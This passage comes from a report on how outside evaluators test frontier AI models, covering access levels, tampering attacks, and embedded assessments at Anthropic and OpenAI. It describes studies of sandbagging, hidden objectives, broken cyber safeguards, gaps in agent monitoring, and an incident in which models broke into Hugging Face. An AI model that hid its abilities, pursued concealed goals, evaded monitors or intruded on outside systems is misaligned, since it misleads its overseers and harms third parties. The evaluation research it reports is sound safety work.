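The letter would still let developers choose their own evaluators, which was the first thing changed in Gujarat. It also does not rule out free tokens, and it covers personal ties only under the general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts. A developer could meet all five conditions and still pick the groups it expected to be most lenient, although having several evaluators would make this harder.

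### Governments, non-profits, companies and rivals

Developers can turn to four main kinds of evaluator, and each has a different weakness.

Government institutes have no commercial stake in the result and can use secret information about weapons and attackers. But they are subject to political pressure. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) mentions a report that the US Commerce Department had chosen Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run its testing centre, CAISI, then changed its mind during hiring. Governments also buy and use the models, and may want their own country's companies to win.

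Government testers also have less authority than their status suggests. After the UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. The institute could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI was still free to release the model, and did so in April 2026.

Non-profits such as METR and SecureBio know particular risks well and often develop the methods that others adopt. Their main weaknesses are that they are small and rely on donors and on developers choosing to give them access. Security can also be a problem. In August 2026, METR disclosed two incidents, in one of which someone stole a key for using public models, though it believes no sensitive information was lost.

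Commercial firms can hire quickly and take on routine work for many clients. Their skill varies, and the developer usually pays them. A specialist firm that sells only evaluations has fewer conflicts of interest than a consultancy that also sells the developer's products, but it may depend more on each contract.

Developers can also test each other. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from tests each had run on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined factual questions when unsure, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. These tests mostly measured propensity, but rivals could test capabilities in the same way.

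A rival has first-rate expertise and no reason to flatter the other company's model, but it may have a reason to exaggerate faults, or to be lenient if it expects the same treatment in return. Developers are also reluctant to show competitors their unreleased models, which most need outside testing. They can also withdraw a rival's access. That same summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

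| Evaluator | Expertise | Independence | Capacity | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Strong, especially on weapons and hacking | No commercial stake, but open to political pressure | Moderate, limited by public budgets | Little over releases unless a law provides it |
| Non-profit | Strong in a few subjects | Good if unpaid, but reliant on donors and access | Small | Can publish, if the contract allows |
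| Commercial firm | Varies widely | Weak if it does other business with the developer | Can grow fastest | Only what the contract gives |
| Rival developer | Strong in most subjects | No reason to flatter, but a direct competitor | Large, but needed for its own models | None |

A government institute is usually the best first choice for testing hacking and weapons capabilities. A specialist non-profit will often know more about newer questions, such as whether a model could automate AI research. Commercial firms are better suited to repeating established tests at scale, where another group can check a sample of their work. Tests by rival developers are useful but should not replace the others.

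Accreditation could help developers and readers to identify competent evaluators, but it would not give those evaluators power over the companies they test.

### A checklist for judging an evaluator

Few evaluators will do well on every row below. Weak answers on money, selection or personal ties matter most when the evaluator cannot publish its evidence, because readers must then rely on its judgement alone.

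| Question | What should lower a reader's confidence |
|---|---|
| Has the evaluator done good work on this particular risk? | Its reputation comes from a different field |
| Who chose it? | The developer did, from several candidates, and gives no reason |
| Who pays, in money or in kind? | The report does not say, or payment depends on the findings |
| Does it do other business with the developer? | It sells the developer's products or advises it on other matters |
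| Do the evaluator, its staff or its main donors own shares in the developer? | It has no published policy on equity |
| What personal ties do the people on this project have? | It discloses none, or lets people with close ties lead the work |
| Who can end the arrangement? | The developer can do so at any time without explaining why |
| Who controls the text? | The developer can edit or veto it, and the evaluator may not say so |
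| Were there enough people and enough time? | A small team draws broad conclusions from a few days' work |
| Has it published findings that a developer disliked? | All its public reports agree with the developers' own conclusions |
| Who has to respond to a bad result? | Nobody outside the company will learn whether it acted |

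## How much access evaluators need

Access matters most when a model fails a test, because the model may have lacked the ability, refused, underperformed on purpose or been run with a poor harness. An evaluator often needs deeper access to tell these apart.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which only lets an evaluator send inputs to a model and read its outputs. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the model's internals and train it further. Grey-box access is anything in between. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

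Critics of black-box evaluation, in which the evaluator sees only a system's inputs and outputs, argue that the results depend heavily on which inputs the evaluator thinks of, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The evaluator also can't tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from the filters around it. And a developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem.

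*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box tests show how the system actually behaves, work on any kind of model, and expose fewer secrets. The two positions are compatible, since one concerns the least access an evaluator should accept and the other concerns the access a rigorous audit requires. Neither specifies how much access an evaluator needs to support a particular claim.

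### Three dimensions and three levels

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box interface, checkpoints, a version without refusals, reasoning traces, filters that evaluators can switch off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over sampling, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any chosen objective, direct access to the filters |
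| Information | System prompt, tools, sensitive topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, design and performance of safeguards | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used in deployment | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

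Log-probabilities show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next token. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input, and gradients show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the result. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples.

The levels are meant to spell out the "appropriate" access that the EU code calls for. Under the code, appropriate practice may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", and Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They would use AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. Their reading of the code is not official, and they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

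Many evaluators have received less access than even AL1 requires. Charnock and colleagues call AL1 the minimum under the code, yet outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 had only a week, a quarter of the required time. At the other end of the scale, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model by January 2026. They considered AL2 feasible for developers because it was unlikely to create significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably deal with any that remained. Some developers had already granted parts of AL2; OpenAI, for example, had offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities.

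A later report from RUSI uses the same three labels but moves raw reasoning traces and system prompts from AL1 to AL2, so an evaluator who reports "AL1 access" should also list what that access included.

### What each kind of model access can reveal

| Access | Capability question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | What can a customer get the product to do, with its safeguards on? |
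| Version without safeguards | What can the model do when it doesn't refuse? |
| Reasoning traces | Did the model fail because it couldn't do the task, misunderstood it, or chose not to? |
| Log-probabilities | How likely is a particular answer, even if it rarely appears? |
| Fine-tuning | Could a little extra training bring out an ability that prompts don't? |
| Weights and activations | Does the model hold relevant knowledge that its answers don't show? |

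Testers using the ordinary interface can miss an ability that a determined attacker or someone who steals the model could reach. Testing the version without safeguards removes that problem, but a model that doesn't tend to refuse may still perform badly for other reasons. Reasoning traces help testers find those reasons, but they are an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer. Casper and colleagues note that models' explanations of their decisions often don't match the real process.

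The value of log-probabilities is easiest to see with a rare answer. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous instruction once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers will probably never see it:

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

With the right interface, the evaluator can supply the instruction and calculate its probability directly, by multiplying the model's probabilities for each token in turn:

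P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This gives the probability of one exact wording, but the model might express the same idea in thousands of ways. It also helps much less with long agent tasks, where success depends on many actions and on how the environment responds. For a multiple-choice test, though, the evaluator can see the probability of the right answer directly instead of estimating it from repeated attempts.

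Customers can fine-tune some commercial models, and anyone can fine-tune a model with published or stolen weights. An evaluator who can't fine-tune these models will underestimate what those people could achieve with them.

Methods that look inside the model are less mature. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. If a simple classifier trained on the model's activations can't tell conservative users from liberal ones, the model is less likely to be treating them differently. An evaluator could use the same approach to look for knowledge about a pathogen. But the classifier might be too simple to find that knowledge, and finding it wouldn't show that the model can use it to complete a task.

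### Evidence that access changes results

The most detailed evidence comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), by Che, Casper and colleagues. They used eight "unlearning" methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and added one public model, for a total of 65 models.

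They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model itself by altering its activations, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it. They measured success with multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score about 25%. These are the results for the original model and the best checkpoint from four of the methods.

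| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator with only black-box access would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge, although one who could fine-tune the model would have found most of it still there. Tamper attack resistance held up better, but it ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation, cutting its score on a test of general answers from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.2.

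Fine-tuning more likely uncovered biology the models already knew than taught it to them. Some of the training text consisted of biology papers, but the attacks used very little training for such large gains. Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a prompt attack that the researchers working on the defences could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. An evaluator can therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might draw out, but the five exceptions show that this estimate can be too low.

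Tampering attacks also helped Che and colleagues predict how well the strongest prompt attack would work. With four measurements per model, including tampering attacks raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. This is a useful but modest gain, from about 59% of variance explained to about 69%.

The 65 models are less varied than they might seem, because all descend from one small model and most are checkpoints from the same eight training runs. Frontier models may respond differently. Still, the experiment addresses the right question for a capability evaluator, and developers had been leaving out this kind of test. Che and colleagues point out that Meta reported no tampering attacks in its safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3, though anyone could download and alter those models. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected such attacks into a standard toolkit.

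**A search for a hidden objective.** *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed its training's scoring system would reward, including odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then looked for anything worrying about the model without knowing what the researchers had done.

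Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model, and it failed. This fits the argument for deeper access, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access. Because the successful teams had both weights and data, their success doesn't show how much each contributed. Some of them made progress by searching the training data, which doesn't require access to the weights. The teams were also looking for a tendency rather than a capability, so the result is only indirect evidence about capability testing.

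*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) shows that evaluators may be unable to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, even with extensive access to it. One team trained models to hide their abilities by imitating weaker models, and another tried to work out which models were doing so. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly at first, and two of five once they could train the models. Tools for reading the models' internals showed promise, but the auditors had trouble interpreting the results and didn't trust them.

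Training worked much better for recovering hidden abilities than for identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored a sandbagging model's full performance. An evaluator may therefore be able to measure what a model can do without proving that it had been holding back. But for some of the most worrying tasks, nobody has a correct demonstration or would want to write one.

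These studies support fine-tuning access more strongly than access to activations. An evaluator who is asked to confirm that a model lacks a dangerous ability should at least request a version without refusals, its reasoning traces and the right to fine-tune it. If the developer says no, the evaluator can still publish a narrower finding, such as that the model failed when prompted in certain ways. Stephen Casper is an author of the 2024 argument, the tampering experiment, the AL1 to AL3 scheme and the assurance levels described below, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among four independent groups would be.

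### Time

METR published its results for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. METR said it had tested the models "in a relatively short time" and with only simple harnesses, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It expected that more effort would produce higher scores. It also said that testing capabilities before release was not by itself enough to manage risk.

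By that summer METR was getting better information, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). It used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a new "assurance checklist" about things that could have made the results misleading. Charnock and colleagues add that OpenAI confirmed to METR that the company's own findings didn't contradict METR's. METR couldn't check these answers independently, but giving a false answer in writing is riskier for a company than not answering.

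The time evaluators get has improved less consistently. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, half of what the EU code considers appropriate for most evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 took four days. Some evaluators now have continuing access through embedded assessments, which largely avoid a short window before release.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests but can't design new ones, build a harness for the particular model or repeat tests that went wrong. Short deadlines also reduce the value of other kinds of access. A team with five days has no use for thousands of pages of internal transcripts, and it may not have time to get a fine-tuning run working.

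Besides causing delay, a longer evaluation period gives the developer more time to change the model, so evaluators may spend four weeks testing a version that nobody will use. Good documentation can save some of that time. Casper and colleagues note that developers may spend weeks finding fine-tuning settings that work, and an evaluator who receives those settings doesn't have to repeat the search. Access to log-probabilities can also reduce the number of attempts needed for a precise score.

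### Access levels and assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, whose names are easy to confuse with those of the access levels, AL1 to AL3. Access levels describe what a developer gives an evaluator, while assurance levels describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, usually one about the whole company.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can use | What they could still miss |
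|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents, a few interviews | Abilities that take sophisticated elicitation to find, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Grey-box access, decision records, samples of training and testing logs, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
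| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Deep access doesn't guarantee high assurance. A team that had the weights of one model for four days would have part of AL3, but it couldn't tell whether the company was running a more dangerous model elsewhere. At AAL-2 the auditors also check that the model they tested is the one the company deployed, and rerun some of the company's tests to see whether it reported the results fairly.

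The two schemes' numbered levels don't match exactly either. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores that are converted into a model's probabilities, at AAL-1, whereas Charnock and colleagues count access to them as grey-box or white-box.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

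These prices are small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model. Skilled people and the company's willingness to open its records are probably harder to get than the money.

### What developers risk by granting access

A developer that opens its systems to evaluators could lose the model's weights, reveal how it trained the model, or help someone misuse it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out these risks in a paper for RUSI, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, after three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts in all. Google supported the project, and developers took part alongside evaluators. The paper's risk ratings are expert judgements because companies have disclosed few incidents from which to calculate them.

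Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a hidden trigger. Read-only access to the weights also carries a high risk of theft. Ordinary queries are among the safest forms of access, but with enough of them a competitor can train its own model on the answers, a process known as distillation. Log-probabilities can also reveal technical secrets, and researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and design.

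| Risk | Main protections that Hurel and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| Theft of the weights, or copying by distillation | Secure hardware, environments that block exports, limits on queries, logs of each session |
| Loss of trade secrets | Interfaces that offer only what the test requires, need-to-know approval, contract terms against copying |
| Misuse of dangerous abilities or findings | Vetting of evaluators, access that depends on clearance, a deadline for telling the developer about dangerous discoveries |
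| Stolen logins and access that never ends | Hardware security keys, automatic expiry, checks for dormant accounts |

The last row may be the most neglected. Stolen logins and forgotten accounts make every other risk worse, and the protections are cheap and standard in computer security. METR lost a key for public models, which shows that evaluators are realistic targets. Handing over a complete copy of a model is far harder to undo. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and someone soon put the full weights on a public file-sharing network.

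Evaluators can do most white-box work without a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting them run their own analyses on the developer's servers through an interface, or develop tests on a practice version of the model before submitting them to run on the real one. Evaluators could do the most sensitive work at the company's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants. Casper and colleagues also point out that companies regularly hire each other's researchers, who may carry more secrets to a competitor than an auditor under contract would.

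Some protections can weaken the evaluation. A developer has a fair reason to log every session and review the queries for signs of theft, but it then learns the evaluator's private test questions and could train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues want the secure environment to also stop the developer from watching or influencing the tests.

Special hardware could eventually satisfy both sides by running the evaluator's test on the developer's model without showing either party the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, a non-profit, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems that weren't in commercial use. Until the technology works at full scale, a separate security team could hold the logs and open them only after a suspected breach.

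A developer may also use security as an excuse to withhold access. Brundage and colleagues propose quick independent mediation when the two sides disagree about access. If the company still refuses without a good reason, they say auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds records. Most capability evaluators have no mediator, but they can at least say publicly what they asked for and didn't get, if their contract allows it.

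### Testing without an agreement

Many researchers have no arrangement with the developer and test the public product as ordinary customers. They can choose what to test and publish without permission. But the developer's terms of service may forbid attempts to get past its safeguards, even when the aim is to report a weakness. A researcher who tries this could be sued or lose the account the work depends on.

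*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two voluntary commitments. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith safety research that follows accepted rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical safe harbour, it would protect the researchers doing this work from having their accounts suspended. Either promise would be weak alone, because the company could still stop a project by suing the researchers or suspending their accounts.

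One objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. A company can't always tell the two apart from their prompts, since both may ask for the same forbidden material. Longpre and colleagues propose that independent bodies such as universities help decide who qualifies, and that researchers be able to appeal suspensions. These measures would also prevent the company from protecting only the researchers it likes. They would take staff and money, though, and researchers without an institution might still struggle to qualify.

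Later proposals attach more conditions. Brundage and colleagues want protection to depend on following established good practice, so that careless auditors don't escape liability. Hurel and colleagues list safe-harbour terms and a duty to tell the developer quickly about dangerous abilities among the clauses for contracts between developers and evaluators. These clauses wouldn't help a researcher who has no contract.

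A company's promise also can't cover harm to anyone else. When the UK AI Security Institute's agents acted against real people and organisations during a cyber test, those people and organisations might have had a complaint, as might the developer. A public prosecutor could still bring a case under computer-crime law unless lawmakers changed that law.

A safe harbour would protect the access researchers already have but would not give them deeper access. They would still face the product's filters and usage limits, so their work is best suited to finding ways around safeguards and showing that a model can do something dangerous.

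## Working inside the company: terms and a worked case

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. Some employees have far more access than others. Charnock and colleagues, in their September 2026 paper on embedded assessments, base the comparison on employees who do similar risk assessments for the company, or on its senior alignment researchers.

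Inspectors work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production, but AI developers first tried this in March 2026. That month one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

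Capability evaluators who work inside a company can test a model with the same tools that staff give it, ask an engineer why a run failed, and see scores for models the company never releases. The developer benefits too, because sensitive material can stay on its own machines instead of being sent over the internet. Evaluators who already know the systems can also start work sooner after an incident. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays" to its research, so a developer has some commercial reason to want problems found early.

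### Seven questions to settle first

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an assessment into seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms apply, what they publish, and whom they tell about serious problems.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators examine at least three subjects: how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. Outsiders can hardly judge these through a remote connection, and the early pilots showed that evaluators can make progress on them from inside. The researchers accept that a fixed list steers evaluators towards problems people already know about, and they want the scope to widen later, for example to the security of model weights. But a wider scope exposes more secrets and requires more expertise than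 one evaluator is likely to have. The three subjects leave out tests of dangerous capabilities, so a developer that follows this recommendation could still need a separate capability evaluation.

Charnock and colleagues propose letting evaluators use internal models and training environments, interview staff, sit in on meetings, and read test results and incident reports. The company should grant any further request unless it gives the evaluators a specific reason for refusing.

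Developers' main objection is likely to be the risk to trade secrets. An evaluator working in the company's office will overhear conversations, and employees may mention worries they have never raised with a manager. The company would consider this a leak, but it may be some of the most useful information the evaluator gets. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, separate rooms, supervision, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. American law already makes some senior bank examiners wait one year before doing paid work for a bank they supervised. With strong enough rules, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to leave for a rival at once. But staff will probably be less frank with an evaluator if someone from the company is listening.

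Charnock and colleagues want assessments to be continuous. A developer changes its models, tools and permissions all the time, and evaluators who stay can check whether a repair worked. Continuous assessment is hard to staff, because a person stationed at one company isn't testing another company's models. Evaluators who spend years in the same office may also come to share its assumptions, which would undo part of the benefit of using outsiders.

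If evaluators work inside the company continuously, there is little left to decide about timing. Charnock and colleagues would accept periodic visits, with extra ones after a serious incident or material change, only as a stopgap. The company may not consider an event material, so an extra visit might not happen when it should. Unannounced visits would give evaluators some control over timing but would be more disruptive.

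Both sides should agree on terms for access, security, independence and legal protection before work starts. The main worry is legal exposure. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. An AI evaluator's findings could become evidence in the same way. While assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by not letting evaluators in.

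Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators should warn the developer about any legal demand for their records and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. Such a clause might persuade a hesitant company to take part, but it would work much like a veto, and readers might never learn that the assessment had started.

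They recommend publishing a detailed report at least every quarter, with the evidence, the main uncertainties and any advice the company has not yet followed. The developer could redact sensitive information but not a finding that merely looks bad. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affects the conclusions. Developers will object that detailed evidence helps their competitors. Three months may also be too long to wait. Brinsa argues that when a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen between an internal advance and its disclosure.

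For escalation, Charnock and colleagues would make one senior employee responsible for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, and the company would then publish a plan saying which recommendations it will adopt. A concern could still go through all these steps without reaching anyone who can overrule the company, so Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to be able to take the most serious cases to a government body as the practice matures. This will help only if that body has the staff and powers to act.

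### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it was "unilaterally committing" to letting evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its arrangement in October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November.

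| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture in lesser roles | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Employee-like for six METR staff, less for the others | Selected models, records and staff, within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
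| Publication | No veto over METR's reports; the other evaluators have more limited rights to publish | Assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Anthropic says that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. It wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and to share their evidence and conclusions with the public. It is also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

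OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a different job. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Goodfire will publish some findings, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

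Apollo's assignment is the most detailed. According to Apollo Research, six of its staff will work inside OpenAI to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not encourage such behaviour.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would give it away if they did.

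Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and a second on the remaining three. It can explain which questions it couldn't assess and how any redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not ask for evidence to be removed merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Another rule covers what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped an important test. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It must either establish the fact independently or get a formal attestation, a statement in which OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

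The rule has a reasonable purpose, because one employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But it also gives the company considerable control over evidence that nobody has written down. Asking for the attestation may also reveal that somebody talked, and in a small team OpenAI could probably guess who.

OpenAI has fired researchers accused of sharing confidential information with METR, and the firing is in dispute. A company can't easily open its offices to outsiders if each employee decides alone which secrets to share with them. But an employee who fears dismissal may keep quiet about a safety problem, even in an interview that the company has approved. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, with protection for those who follow it, would help both the company and its employees.

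### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Several researchers think OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes. She also objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

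OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

Transluce, one of OpenAI's own assessors, supports the critics on the main point. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. From early December, Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, some internal tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

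Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction, because the reason for working inside a company is largely that some risks arise before release. Transluce's public report will cover OpenAI's released models, which outsiders could already study to some extent.

The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to that committee. The agreement is close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend on escalation but far from it on duration, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027.

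Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but concludes that the company has not met Altman's pledge. That seems right, because few employees are restricted to a four-month stay and approved contacts. Such a visit can still produce good research, and OpenAI calls this a first phase. The pilots will be easier to defend if the 2027 terms are broader.

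### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most substantial result so far from this kind of access is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR did most of the work under narrower terms, before Anthropic announced the employee-like arrangement in October. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR got more than it had expected.

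Bot Mutiny reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October, just over 11 weeks, and held about 15 interviews. The staff time comes to roughly 28 weeks of work for one person.

The team saw data on each main stage of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, staff numbers, employee surveys, and forecasts for a future model. It did not test the unreleased models and had not asked to, so the assessment is closer to a study of company records than to the agent tasks described at the start of this report. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about that division.

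METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025:

r = (points gained per year after October 2025) / (points gained per year before)

METR estimates that r is 1.9. In a hypothetical example, scores that rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 in the later one would give that ratio. At that rate, Anthropic makes almost as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

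METR dated each internal model from the day when most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. The newer internal models make a lasting change in the rate of progress look more likely. Without them, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes further and argues that the internal models rule out a single jump.

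### How firm is the figure of 1.9?

METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

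| Analysis | Current rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when it includes all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the figure of 1.4 could be misleading.

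A slow start would have a similar effect, and Anthropic seems to have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. In the invented example, if the normal pace had been 12 points a year instead of 10, the same 19 points would give a ratio of about 1.6 instead of 1.9.

The overall judgement of "about twice" also draws on evidence besides the index, and most but not all of the METR team agreed with it. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to mark. Nobody knows how far the gains carry over to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

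### How much of the increase is due to AI

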